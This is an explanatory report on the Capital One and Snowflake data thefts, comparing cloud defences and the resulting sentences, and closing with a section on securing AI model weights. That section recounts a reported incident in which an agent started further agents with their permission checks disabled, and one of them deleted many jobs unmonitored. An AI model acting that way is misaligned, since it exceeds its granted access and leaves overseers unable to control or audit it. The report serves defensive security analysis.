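The thieves exported data through an internal stage, but Snowflake users can also export a table directly to storage outside Snowflake. Snowflake describes three settings that restrict this. One stops users from exporting to an address they type into the command, and the other two require external stages to use a connection an administrator has approved. Without these settings, a thief could send a table directly to their own bucket.

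The consultancy phData (2024) recommended the ban on typed addresses on 4 April 2024, ten days before thieves started copying AT&T's records. The ban would not have stopped the sequence of commands that Mandiant published, because GET downloads files from internal stages and needs no typed address. phData also recommended single sign-on with MFA and a strict network policy for every user, either of which would have blocked a login with a stolen password.

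Another setting blocks exports to internal stages, and it is the only export setting that directly affects the thieves' usual method. When it is on, the COPY INTO command fails, so there is nothing in the stage to download. Removing users' right to create stages would not prevent these exports, because Snowflake gives every user a personal stage.

But the setting was weak in 2024. According to Snowflake's *Changes to the PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL and PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES parameters*, it applied user by user until a change in 2025, and any user could set it at that level. A thief logged in as a user could therefore presumably have turned it off. Since the change, an administrator can set it for the whole account, although a setting for an individual user takes precedence.

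Even an export ban that the thieves could not reverse would have let them run SELECT queries, which they sometimes used to take tables directly. Snowflake can't block SELECT without making the database useless to analysts. The ban would probably have slowed the thieves and forced them to change their scripts, but a network policy would have kept them out.

Column masking hides a column's real values from all but certain roles. An administrator attaches a rule to the column, and Snowflake shows everyone else asterisks or a stand-in, both in query results and in exports. This would have been valuable at Advance Auto Parts, where few analysts can have needed job applicants' full Social Security numbers. It would have helped AT&T less, because the company had already left names out of its call records, and a table of calls with the phone numbers masked is of little use. AT&T could have replaced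 each number with a consistent stand-in, so that its analysts could still follow patterns of calls. Like narrower permissions, masking fails if the stolen login has a role that sees the real values.

### Limits on how much one identity can read

Neither Amazon's storage nor Snowflake has a simple setting to cap the volume of data a user can take, though a cap seems the obvious defense against bulk theft. Amazon's software decides each request separately, and the conditions in AWS's guides to data perimeters cover who is asking, which resource they want and where they are, but not how much they have already read. Snowflake can limit how much computing power a customer's queries use, which controls spending, but exporting a terabyte may need only 15 minutes of computing time.

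Alarms are easier to get. Amazon can count the bytes people download from a bucket, and customers can set an alarm on the total. Snowflake's byte counts are unreliable, so its customers have to count exported rows instead.

Normal bulk jobs make an alarm on the total data read from a bank's storage almost useless. If a backup program reads 2 terabytes every night, the 30 gigabytes that Thompson took would add only 1.5 percent, so a limit has to apply to each identity. A firewall might read 50 megabytes of rules in a day, so the bank could cap the firewall's role at 1 gigabyte, 20 times the normal amount. Thompson, who used that role, would have reached the cap after taking about a thirtieth of the data. If the applications were spread evenly through the files, the theft would have exposed roughly 3.5 million people instead of 106 million.

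The same arithmetic works for a data warehouse. Let *c* be the number of rows a user may export per day, *d* the number of days the thief has access and *u* the number of stolen logins. The most the thief can take is:

maximum loss = *c* × *d* × *u*

A daily cap of 10 million rows per login would have limited a thief using one login to 120 million rows over the 12 days from 14 to 25 April. AT&T reportedly lost 50 billion records, so this generous cap would have protected more than 99 percent of them. The cap and the daily figures for the bank are invented, but the thieves took so much more than ordinary users do that the exact numbers matter little.

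An analyst who moves a table to a new system, or prepares several years of data for an audit, has a legitimate reason to exceed the cap but must ask for an exception. If that happens often, administrators tend to raise the limit or leave exceptions in place after the job is done. A cap also can't protect the identities that make the largest copies every night. A thief who steals the backup program's credentials can copy everything without exceeding the program's normal volume, so those identities need a network rule instead.

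Companies would also have to build the cap themselves, for example by running a program that adds up each user's exports and suspends anyone who exceeds the cap. Such a program acts only after an export appears in the logs, and a single large export can finish before then. Blocking exports over the limit would require another system between the user and the data, and that system could fail.

### Decoy data

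A decoy is a file or table that looks valuable but nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any attempt to read it raises an alert. Unlike a volume alarm, a decoy doesn't require the company to know what normal activity looks like.

Capital One could have created a decoy bucket with a tempting name, given every role permission to read it, and set an alert for any read. Thompson copied buckets in bulk, so she would very likely have copied the decoy too. The alert would have come within the first hours of the theft. The order in which she took the buckets is unknown, so she might have copied the real data before the alert came.

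In Snowflake, the thieves looked through many more tables than the accounts' owners normally opened. If a thief opens *k* of an account's *N* tables at random, and *m* of the tables are decoys, the chance of hitting at least one is approximately:

chance = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*

If a thief opens 240 of 5,000 tables at random, ten decoy tables give a 39 percent chance of an alert and fifty give 91 percent. Thieves don't choose at random, and a decoy named after Social Security numbers should attract them much sooner. But a thief who already knows which table to take won't open a decoy.

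Decoys can also cause false alarms. Backup programs and tools that search for sensitive data open everything, so the company has to exclude them from the alerts, and a thief using one of their identities then won't trigger one. Curious employees also open tables with interesting names. These are much smaller problems than sorting through every large export.

Fake rows inside a real table can identify the owner of stolen data if it turns up for sale, but they don't stop a theft or reveal it while it is happening. A company can add a few invented customers with email addresses that it monitors and uses nowhere else. If the stolen records that Mandiant received in April 2024 had contained a known fake customer, the owner could have recognized the data as its own in minutes.

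### How many companies use perimeters

The network rules would have done the most to stop both thefts. The main reason more companies didn't have them is that a company has to know every legitimate route to its data before it can block the others.

AWS gives examples of what a broad rule can break. When Amazon automatically copies files from one bucket to another, the requests come from Amazon's network, not the customer's. Its data-processing service Glue can run inside a customer's VPC but also use the customer's role to make requests from outside it. Business partners may need access from their own networks. The customer can exempt a role by labeling it, but must then stop people from adding the label to other roles. AWS's own published example of the rule that ties credentials to a server blocked servers from mounting encrypted disks until AWS corrected it in April 2023.

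Snowflake's customers have similar trouble with programs in Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which connect from address ranges that Microsoft changes from time to time. *Automating Snowflake Network Policies for Azure Services* (2025) describes how to have Snowflake download Microsoft's current list and update the allowed addresses. A company that allows all of Azure also allows connections from any thief who rents a server there. Snowflake's *Azure private endpoints for internal stages* warns that setting up a private connection to a stage may cut off programs that already use it over the public internet.

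Adoption is growing, but mostly in small pieces. In its November 2026 study Datadog found that 55 percent of organizations used data perimeters in Amazon's cloud, up from 40 percent in 2025:

| Where the rule is | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| Private endpoint policies | 13% | 19% |
| Service control policies, for all identities | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Resource control policies, for all data | 0.1% | 0.4% |
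| Any of these | 40% | 55% |

The 55 percent figure is generous because Datadog counted an organization if any one of its policies contained a relevant condition, so a company with a rule on one bucket out of 700 qualifies. Many of the conditions on Datadog's list check only which account or organization a request belongs to, and Thompson's requests would have passed such a check. The 2026 study also counted some newly released conditions, which may explain part of the increase. The figures for organization-wide rules are a better guide to how many companies have a perimeter around all their data. Those figures are tiny, although 96 percent of the organizations already use the Amazon feature these rules require.

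The difficulty is a better reason to introduce rules gradually than to have none. AWS recommends applying network conditions first to the identities whose credentials a thief is most likely to obtain and misuse. An internet-facing server whose role can access storage is an obvious candidate. Newer conditions also reduce upkeep. AWS describes one that specifies the accounts from which requests may come, so the customer no longer has to maintain a list of networks.

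Capital One would still have had to pick the right role. It apparently didn't realize how much the firewall's role could read, so it might not have listed that role as dangerous. A rule covering every internet-facing server would have avoided this problem without anyone needing to know what each role could read.

### The controls compared

Rackspace's *Capital One data breach* recommended that companies regularly review their roles and remove permissions they don't need, and Amazon already sold a tool for finding such permissions in 2019. The controls most likely to have prevented a theft outright are these permission reviews, a network rule and, for Snowflake, MFA. Each control in the table is assumed to be set up correctly and to be the only new protection.

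| Control | Effect on the 2019 theft | Effect on the 2024 thefts | Did it exist then? | Cost or failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role limited to its job | Keeps the card applications out of reach | Small for analysts who need whole tables | Yes, both times | Someone has to review what each role uses |
| Metadata service version 2, enforced | Probably stops it | None | Not until November 2019 | Breaks older programs |
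| MFA | None, since a server's role has no login | Stops most logins with stolen passwords | Yes, but administrators could not require it within Snowflake | Does not cover tokens or keys |
| Rule or policy on network addresses | Stops it, unless the firewall could also relay the storage requests | Stops the logins | Yes, both times | Lists need upkeep, and gaps in them block legitimate work |
| Rules on trusted identities and resources only | None | None | Partly in 2019 | Genuine credentials pass the test |
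| Alert on credentials used off their server | Early warning, probably too late to save the files | Does not apply | Yes, since 2017 | Needs someone to respond, and learns to ignore repeated activity |
| Private connection without a network policy | None | None | Yes | Public logins still work |
| Ban on exports to outside addresses | Does not apply | None on the usual route | Yes | Leaves internal stages open |
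| Ban on exports to internal stages | Does not apply | Blocks the usual route, but not SELECT | Yes, user by user | The thief could probably turn it off |
| Masking or tokenizing sensitive fields | Already protected most US Social Security numbers | Hides those fields unless the stolen role can see them | Yes, both times | Analysts lose detail they may need |
| Cap on volume for each identity | Cuts the loss to a small fraction | Cuts the loss to a small fraction | Only if the customer built it | Interrupts rare large jobs and cannot protect backup identities |
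| Decoy buckets and tables | Very likely raises an alert | Likely raises an alert if the thief explores | Yes, if the customer made them | Does not block anything |

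## The people convicted and their sentences, 2019 to 2026

Because controls were missing, the thieves needed little money and few helpers. Thompson worked alone from home with a scanning script, a VPN subscription and Tor, which is free. She knew S3 from her time at Amazon, but she copied the files with a standard command.

The Snowflake group needed less expertise because it could search criminal markets for passwords that others had stolen, according to Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (2024). Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026) reports that Wagenius worked with three alleged accomplices: Moucka, Binns and Kenneth Schuchman. Prosecutors said that Schuchman, who had pleaded guilty in 2019 to running a large network of hijacked devices, helped with the extortion. Wagenius also helped develop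 SSH Brute, a tool for obtaining logins (SSH is a common way to log in to a remote server). He was a teenager when the conspiracy he later admitted began in April 2023.

### How investigators identified them

Thompson put her full name on the page containing her commands, then told a stranger about it. Wagenius used the alias Kiberphant0m, but he said in online chats that he was in the Army and stationed in South Korea. Krebs on Security published those details in late November 2024, and the authorities arrested him less than a month later.

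Moucka changed nicknames often and sometimes used several at once. As Judische, he admitted a role in the Snowflake thefts in a story that Krebs on Security published in September 2024, which described Judische as a software engineer from Ontario. Canadian police photographed Moucka on 21 October and arrested him nine days later, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The police probably knew who he was before the story appeared, since the case involved agencies in several countries, but how they first identified him is not public. He had also threatened and harassed the security researchers who were helping to track him down.

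All three therefore gave outsiders useful information about themselves. That may be partly a selection effect, because a thief who told nobody about the theft would be less likely to appear in a court record.

### Thompson's trial and the security research defence

After the FBI arrested Thompson in July 2019, a magistrate judge kept her in custody as a flight risk and a danger to others. Judge Robert Lasnik released her to await trial after she had spent about 100 days in custody.

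Prosecutors in the Capital One case charged Paige Thompson with ten crimes: one count of wire fraud, seven of computer fraud and abuse, one of access-device fraud and one of aggravated identity theft. In June 2022 a jury in Seattle convicted her of wire fraud and six of the computer fraud counts, two of them misdemeanours. It acquitted her of access-device fraud and aggravated identity theft.

The second acquittal, on the charge of aggravated identity theft, spared her a mandatory two years in prison on top of any other prison term. If the jury had convicted her of that charge, Lasnik could not have sentenced her to time served.

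Thompson's lawyers argued that she was doing good-faith security research, in which people look for flaws so that the owners can fix them. Some of what she did resembled research, since researchers also scan the internet for badly configured servers, and her lawyers suggested that she might have written the note that warned Amazon about the bank's open proxy. But researchers don't need to copy 100 million people's data to prove that a flaw exists, and they don't mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Thompson also didn't use the email address that Capital One had for reports from outsiders, which is where Valentine sent hers.

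The defence worried some people who work in security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law filed a brief supporting the government's later appeal, according to CyberScoop's *Capital One hacker Paige Thompson got too light a sentence*. The center took no position on the length of the sentence, but it was concerned that people might think Lasnik had been lenient because he accepted the research argument, which would blur the line between honest researchers and thieves. The appeals court did not mention good-faith research in its opinion, but it observed that Thompson could have pointed out the flaws without stealing anything.

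### The first sentence

Federal sentencing guidelines give a range of months based on the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's criminal record. The judge must calculate the range but can go above or below it for good reasons. Thompson had no significant record, but her range was high because of her victims' losses, which the Ninth Circuit put at $40 million or more.

Nobody at the hearing in 2022 asked for a sentence within the range:

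| Source | Proposed or imposed sentence |
|---|---|
| Guidelines, as Lasnik calculated them | 168 to 210 months in prison |
| Prosecutors | 84 months in prison, then five years of supervised release |
| Probation office, main recommendation | 24 months in prison |
| Probation office, alternative | Time served and five years of probation, including three years of home incarceration |
| Thompson's lawyers | Time served and three years of supervised release |
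| Lasnik's sentence | Time served and five years of probation, including three years of home detention |

Lasnik also ordered 50 hours of community service a year and, at a later hearing, more than $40 million in restitution. He called the theft "a terrible crime" but distinguished Thompson from someone who steals data and immediately tries to sell it. He gave weight to her autism, her past trauma, and the difficulties she would face in prison as a transgender woman.

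Lasnik also conceded the prosecutors' main point about deterrence. He said that some people would weigh a 100-day sentence against the chance of making a couple of hundred million dollars and decide to take the risk.

### Why the Ninth Circuit vacated it

The government appealed, and in March 2025 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to send the case back for resentencing. Judge Danielle Forrest, writing for the majority, held that Lasnik had overemphasized Thompson's personal story and that several of his findings had no support in the evidence.

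Lasnik had found that Thompson was "tortured and tormented" about what she did. The majority replied that she had bragged about the thefts, encouraged others to hack vulnerable accounts, looked at forums for trading stolen credit cards and threatened to leak the data. It also rejected what it read as his findings that she had not acted maliciously and had done nothing bad before the FBI caught her.

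The majority thought Lasnik had given too little weight to deterrence. Fraud takes planning, so the prospect of prison should influence people considering it, and hackers can commit this kind of fraud from home with a good chance of escaping notice. Lasnik had also said he was confident Thompson would not reoffend, without addressing the $40,000 in mining proceeds she withdrew while awaiting trial or her unauthorized use of a computer after the verdict.

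The last ground was the gap between Thompson's sentence and those of other defendants. Federal courts imposed sentences in 5,208 theft, property destruction and fraud cases in 2022. The median loss was $160,737 and the average sentence was 23 months. She caused a loss about 250 times the median and served about 20 months less than the average sentence.

Judge Jennifer Sung dissented. Appeals judges are supposed to overturn a sentence only if the trial judge abused his discretion, and she thought her colleagues had simply preferred a harsher one. She argued that they had misread Lasnik. He had said that Thompson was less malicious than someone who sells stolen data, and that she was caught before she did anything bad, or good, *with the data*. Sung also pointed to Thompson's state of mind in her messages to Valentine, where she wrote that she didn't care whether it ended in jail or death.

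Sung also objected to treating the sentence as only 100 days long. The sentence came with 26 conditions, including monitoring software on Thompson's computers, polygraph tests every three months and three years of location monitoring. Prosecutors had told Lasnik that deterrence did not require a sentence within the guidelines. They had given him only one general line about disparity and did not produce the statistics until the appeal.

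Sung's reading of the disputed remarks is more natural, and there was evidence for both views of Thompson's state of mind, which is usually a reason to leave the trial judge's finding alone. The majority's arguments about deterrence and Thompson's breaches of her release conditions were stronger. Lasnik had described why a light sentence might encourage other hackers but barely explained why he imposed one anyway. The statistics are weaker support than they seem because they combine hackers with many other kinds of thieves and fraudsters.

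### The second sentence

In November 2025 Lasnik imposed almost the same sentence again. He gave Thompson no more prison time, but ordered five years of supervised release, including three years of home confinement, and 250 hours of community service. He kept the restitution at $40.7 million. According to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, he admitted he had done a "poor job of articulating the reasons" the first time.

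Prosecutors again asked for 84 months, below the guidelines range, which was now 135 to 168 months. Lasnik considered each factor the law requires and concluded that prison would be more punishment than necessary. This time he also had three years of evidence about how Thompson behaved under supervision. She had performed poorly on probation at times but eventually complied, and she had not reoffended.

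He accepted that the appeals court had found probation alone too weak to deter others, but decided that other considerations outweighed this in a "unique case". Thompson had been unemployed and extremely depressed in 2019, had not made money from the stolen data, and had alerted someone who could tell Capital One. (In the same messages, she had threatened to distribute the data.) He also doubted that she would get appropriate medical care in prison, given the current administration's order on transgender inmates. The appeals court had criticized him in March for speculating about future prison policy, but by then the policy had changed.

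The government could have argued that Lasnik had disregarded the appeals court's view on deterrence. No second appeal is publicly known.

The restitution order will last longer than Thompson's home confinement. Lasnik expected it to leave her living from paycheck to paycheck until she retires. At $1,000 a month, she would need more than 3,000 years to pay it all, so in practice the order will take part of her income for decades, and Capital One will recover very little of its loss from her.

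### Moucka's guilty plea

Canadian police arrested Moucka on 30 October 2024 on a provisional warrant from the United States. An indictment filed the next month accused him and Binns of hacking at least 10 organizations and stealing sensitive information, 404 Media reported. Canada extradited him in July 2025, according to the Justice Department.

On 5 August 2026 Moucka pleaded guilty in Seattle to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and a related conspiracy. The Justice Department gave three sums of money:

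- The conspirators received over $2.5 million in ransoms.
- Moucka personally obtained at least $495,000.
- The victim companies lost over $9.5 million, not counting losses to their customers, who number at least 100 million.

AT&T's reported payment would be about 15 percent of the ransom total. Most of the 165 victims probably paid nothing, because if each had paid even a tenth of what AT&T reportedly did, the payments would have come to about $6 million, more than twice the ransom total.

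The figure for losses looks low, at about $58,000 per victim. That would cover little of what a large company spends on lawyers, investigators and letters to millions of customers. Prosecutors gave the total as a minimum and may have counted only losses they could readily document. Even that minimum is almost four times the ransom the group received.

Moucka also admitted making further threats against a victim, using stolen data about a government officer and the close family of a former officer.

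The Record's *Canadian man pleads guilty to Snowflake hacks that led to 165 breaches* reported that he faces at least two years in prison for the identity theft and up to 32 years in all. The court scheduled his sentencing for 27 October 2026. As of early December, no outcome is publicly known. The court may have postponed the hearing, as it did with Wagenius's, which moved from October 2025 to September 2026.

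### Wagenius, a serving soldier

Wagenius held a secret security clearance and committed his crimes while on active duty, first in South Korea and later in Texas. According to Krebs on Security, Paul Russell of the Defense Criminal Investigative Service said investigators took the case very seriously from the start because it was unique, it involved an insider, and they did not yet know what they were dealing with. Kapko (2026) reports in *Army soldier sentenced for spree of attacks on AT&T, Snowflake* that Wagenius tried to sell stolen data to a foreign intelligence service and searched online for information about defecting to Russia.

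He pleaded guilty in two cases. In the first, he admitted unlawfully transferring confidential phone records. In the second, in July 2025, he admitted conspiracy to commit wire fraud, extortion in relation to computer fraud, and aggravated identity theft. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Soldier Pleads Guilty to Hacking and Extortion Scheme*, the conspirators tried to extort at least $1 million from their victims and used some of the stolen data for SIM-swapping (taking over another person's phone number).

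He demanded $500,000 from AT&T several times but never got it. Prosecutors calculated that he made about $1,500 from selling stolen data, and they thought he also wanted status among other hackers. After Moucka's arrest, he posted call records and threatened to release more unless he was paid. Markovic reported that the wording of one post suggested he was retaliating for the arrest.

On 25 September 2026 a federal court in Seattle sentenced him to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay $294,978 in restitution. The mandatory term for identity theft accounts for 24 of those months, and the other offenses in both cases account for the remaining 46.

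Prosecutors credited Wagenius with pleading guilty quickly and cooperating, but he kept getting into trouble. Days after agents seized his devices in December 2024, he bought a new laptop against his commanding officer's order and used it in the barracks for five days, hiding his location with a VPN. In September 2025, according to the prosecutors' sentencing memo, which Krebs on Security published, he used other inmates' email accounts to ask someone outside to query a commercial AI tool for him. He requested weaknesses in Windows, working code to exploit them, and research on escaping from prison. He sometimes claimed the Windows requests were for a book. Wagenius said he had been looking for weaknesses to report to the Bureau of Prisons, and prosecutors knew of no evidence that he had exploited any.

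### Binns and the Turkish passport

John Binns has not stood trial, so the accusations against him remain unproven. Besides the Snowflake indictment, he faces charges over a 2021 breach at the phone company T-Mobile that exposed the personal information of at least 76 million customers.

He was in a Turkish prison in 2024, awaiting possible extradition. Krebs on Security reported in August 2026, citing sources close to the investigation, that he had been released, had recently become a Turkish citizen and was active online again. Turkish law bars the extradition of Turkish citizens. If the report is correct, American prosecutors will have to wait until he travels to a country that will extradite him or Turkey revokes his citizenship.

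Spanish police arrested Tyler Buchanan, a British hacker, at an airport in Mallorca in June 2024. He is now serving six years in an American prison for his part in a phishing campaign that stole more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026).

### Harm, motive and punishment

Crimes that did more damage did not bring longer sentences. For example, Robert Purbeck of Idaho, who hacked 19 victims and tried to extort an orthodontist, was sentenced to 10 years, according to the Justice Department's *Idaho Man Sentenced for Computer Hacking and Extortion Scheme*.

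| Person | Harm | Demanded ransom or stole money? | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | At least $40 million in losses; data on 98 million Americans from Capital One alone | No ransom, but mined cryptocurrency at victims' expense | About 100 days |
| Wagenius | $294,978 in restitution; at least 10 organizations | Yes | 70 months |
| Moucka | Over $9.5 million in losses, shared with accomplices; at least 165 organizations | Yes | At least 24 months, final term not known |
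| Buchanan | Over $11.6 million stolen in the campaign | Yes | 72 months |
| Purbeck | Data on more than 132,000 people | Yes | 120 months |

Thompson took data on more than 700 times as many people as Purbeck did, but her time in custody was about 3 percent of the length of his sentence. She also caused around four times the loss that prosecutors attribute to the whole Snowflake group, though the two totals may count different costs.

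Motive explains part of the difference. The four men used what they stole to get money from people, or tried to. Thompson considered doing the same, but the only money she is known to have made came from mining cryptocurrency. People whose Social Security numbers were in her files were better off than those whose numbers ShinyHunters put up for sale, even if the breach cost the bank just as much.

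But most of the gap comes from one judge's view of one defendant. Prosecutors acknowledged her circumstances and asked for half the bottom of the original range, but that was still 84 months, longer than Wagenius's term. Comments by two of the three appeals judges suggest that a different judge could easily have agreed with the prosecutors.

### Deterrence

A hacker who thinks about punishment at all has to consider the chance of getting caught as well as the sentence:

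expected time in prison = chance of being caught × length of sentence

If a hacker puts the chance of being caught at 5 percent (an invented figure), a 70-month sentence works out to an expected 3.5 months, about as long as Thompson spent in custody. Doubling the chance of capture has the same effect in this formula as doubling the sentence. The hacker may also guess far too low, particularly after reading that Thompson, Moucka and Wagenius all gave themselves away by talking, a mistake the hacker may expect to avoid.

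The timing gives little support to the idea that Thompson's light sentence encouraged the Snowflake thefts. Wagenius's conspiracy began about six months after her sentencing, but Krebs on Security traces Moucka's break-ins back to at least 2020, when Thompson was still awaiting trial. Arrests did not stop this kind of theft. ShinyHunters was extorting companies with data from Snowflake accounts in April 2026, when Moucka and Wagenius were both in custody. None of this rules out a deterrent effect, because there is no record of people who considered stealing data and decided against it.

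The evidence from those convicted contradicts a simple link between harsh treatment and good behaviour. Thompson spent three years at liberty under supervision without reoffending. Wagenius bought a laptop days after a police search and looked for software flaws from inside a prison. But they are very different people, and the close monitoring of Thompson's computers may have done as much to prevent reoffending as any change of heart.

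The best argument for Wagenius's sentence may be that prison keeps a thief away from computers most of the time. It does not restrain Binns. American prosecutors had already charged him over the T-Mobile breach, and if their later accusations are true, those charges did not stop him from taking part in the Snowflake thefts.

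## What the thefts imply for AI model weights held in the cloud

The thieves convicted so far took records about people, which they could sell or hold for ransom. AI companies store model weights on the same kind of cloud infrastructure. A thief with enough hardware could use stolen weights directly, running the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or fees.

### How long a model takes to copy

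Developers commonly store each weight, also called a parameter, in two bytes. A model with one trillion of them takes up:

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the weights of its Claude models as "multi-terabyte" but gave no exact figure. The 2024 thefts were of the same order of magnitude, as the sellers of the stolen data claimed to have 1.3 terabytes from Ticketmaster alone.

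The copying times at four speeds are:

| Speed of the connection | Capital One's application data (30 GB) | A one-trillion-parameter model (2 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 min | 4 h 27 min |
| 100 megabits per second | 40 min | 1 day 20 h |
| 10 megabits per second | 6 h 40 min | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 2 days 19 h | 185 days |

A limit on transfer speed therefore protects weights far better than it protects customer records. If Capital One had held Thompson to 1 megabit per second, she would still have copied everything within three days, and the bank took 117 days to find out. At the same speed, a thief would need six months to copy the model.

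How much that delay is worth depends on when somebody notices. Let *r* be the speed limit in bits per second, *t* the number of seconds before the company stops the thief, and *S* the size of the model in bits:

share copied = *r* × *t* / *S*

In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median victim took 14 days to learn of the intruder. In that time, an intruder limited to 1 megabit per second could copy 7.6 percent of the model, and one limited to 10 megabits per second could copy 76 percent. If the company took 117 days, as Capital One did, the intruder could copy 63 percent even at the slower rate.

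A thief who took 7.6 percent of Capital One's applications would have had data on about 8 million people. The same share of a model's weights is of very little use, because the weights depend on one another and the model won't work with most of them missing.

### What carries over from 2019 and 2024

A server that answers questions with one model needs to read only that model's files. If its role can also read the company's unreleased models, it has more access than it needs, as Capital One's firewall did, and a weakness in the server exposes all the models.

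AI companies also have a kind of identity that hardly existed in 2019, the agent, which is an AI program that carries out long tasks, often with the permissions of the employee who started it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, retells an incident that Anthropic disclosed. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletions. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

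Nobody stole anything in that case, but the agents had working credentials and more freedom than they needed. Nobody kept a log that could have triggered an alert, so a less obvious mistake might have gone unnoticed.

Thieves with valid credentials are as much of a problem for model weights as for database tables. A server copies the weights in bulk whenever it loads a model, so a thief with the server's credentials would send much the same request.

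Alarms on the total volume of data leaving storage would also be poor at detecting theft. Suppose a company runs a 2-terabyte model on 1,000 groups of servers and restarts them all after an update. The storage service sends out 2,000 terabytes that day, so one extra copy adds only 0.1 percent. The company instead has to measure the data crossing the edge of its own network, where even one terabyte moving in an unusual direction should stand out.

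### Where weights differ from customer records

| | Customer records | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Many tables or buckets, sometimes hundreds | A few very large files, with copies on many servers |
| Legitimate readers | Analysts, reporting programs, contractors | The servers that run the model and a small number of staff |
| Normal exports | Frequent, to many destinations | Rare, to known destinations |
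| Value of a partial copy | Roughly in proportion to its size | Little |
| Likely signs after a theft | Advertisements, ransom demands, fraud | Possibly none |

Most of these differences help the defender. A company can list the few identities that may read a set of weights and the networks they may read from, and treat every other request as an emergency. This would be impractical for a bank with thousands of roles. Data perimeter rules are also easier to apply because the company knows almost every legitimate route to the files. It rarely has to send a model to a business partner, while an analyst may export a table every week.

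The weights of a popular model are harder to lock away than a rarely used file because a company must copy them onto every server that answers customers' requests. In its February inventory, Anthropic listed its main models as available through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure as well as its own service. It also supplied models for government work in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Developers may hold stray copies too. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, mentions weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres.

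*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, by an outside critic, argues that weights can be at most as secure as the computing providers that host them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its own set of safety rules, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic reads that promise as including such teams at the cloud companies themselves, which Anthropic seems unlikely to be able to resist.

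The argument is strong on the general point, since a developer can't fix a flaw in someone else's data centre, but it is weaker as proof of a broken promise. A provider's employee may have physical access to a machine without permission to read its data, and the developer can encrypt the files and control the keys. But the servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the developer still relies on the provider at that stage.

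### A theft that nobody announces

Both thefts came to light partly because the thieves drew attention to them. A criminal who stole model weights might also alert the company, for example by threatening to publish the weights.

A government or rival company that stole a model to use it would have good reason to keep the theft secret. It could run the model on its own machines while the original kept working normally, and no customers would report fraud. The developer might notice that a competitor's product behaved oddly like its own, but the resemblance could have an innocent explanation, or the competitor could have copied the model in some way other than stealing its weights.

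The dwell times that Mandiant reports may understate how long a theft of model weights would go unnoticed, since nearly half of the victims in 2025 learned of the breach from the attacker or another outsider. If neither alerts the company, it has to rely entirely on its own monitoring.

In April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the route the same day, but it had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The contractors could send questions to the models but did not get the weights. The incident still shows that a company that takes security seriously can depend on external notification,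 which requires someone outside to know about the access and be willing to report it.

### RAND's attacker categories

The most widely used framework for securing model weights comes from the research institute RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers by the resources they can put into one operation and defined five security levels to match. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, RAND identified 38 distinct attack vectors and estimated how feasible each would be for each category of attacker.

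| Attacker category | Rough scale of one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
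| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Thompson belongs in category 2 because she wrote her own scanning program, kept the scheme going for hundreds of hours and hid her IP address, which is more than a few days' work by an amateur. The argument for category 1 is that her scan was untargeted and she spent little time on most of her victims. She wasn't an insider, despite her old job at Amazon, because she had left long before the scans and got her credentials from outside.

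The Snowflake group is harder to place on RAND's scale, which measures the effort behind a particular operation. Its attack on a typical victim was category 2 work. The group spent about eight months on at least 165 customers, an average of about a day and a half each, and used passwords that other criminals had stolen and mostly ordinary database software. With several members and months of work behind it, the group also resembles the syndicates in category 3, and it might have managed more against a single target.

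On this reading, SL2 should have been enough to stop both thefts. Capital One had a large cybersecurity department but still fell short of SL2 in the areas that mattered, and the size of an AI company's department is an equally poor guide to its security level. A company that could have stopped Thompson and Moucka would not necessarily be able to stop a state, which could spend a year studying one target.

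### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier in the company's own policy that is distinct from RAND's SL3. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the new protections included a limit on outbound traffic. Anthropic's account of the measures listed these "egress bandwidth controls" alongside controls on employees' software and a rule that two people must authorize sensitive access. The stated aim was to protect the weights from non-state thieves.

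The limit relies on the weights being large. Anthropic expected to set it low enough that a thief already deep in its systems would have great difficulty copying all the weights before someone noticed. The February 2026 report doesn't state the limit's value, so outsiders can't use it in the formula above.

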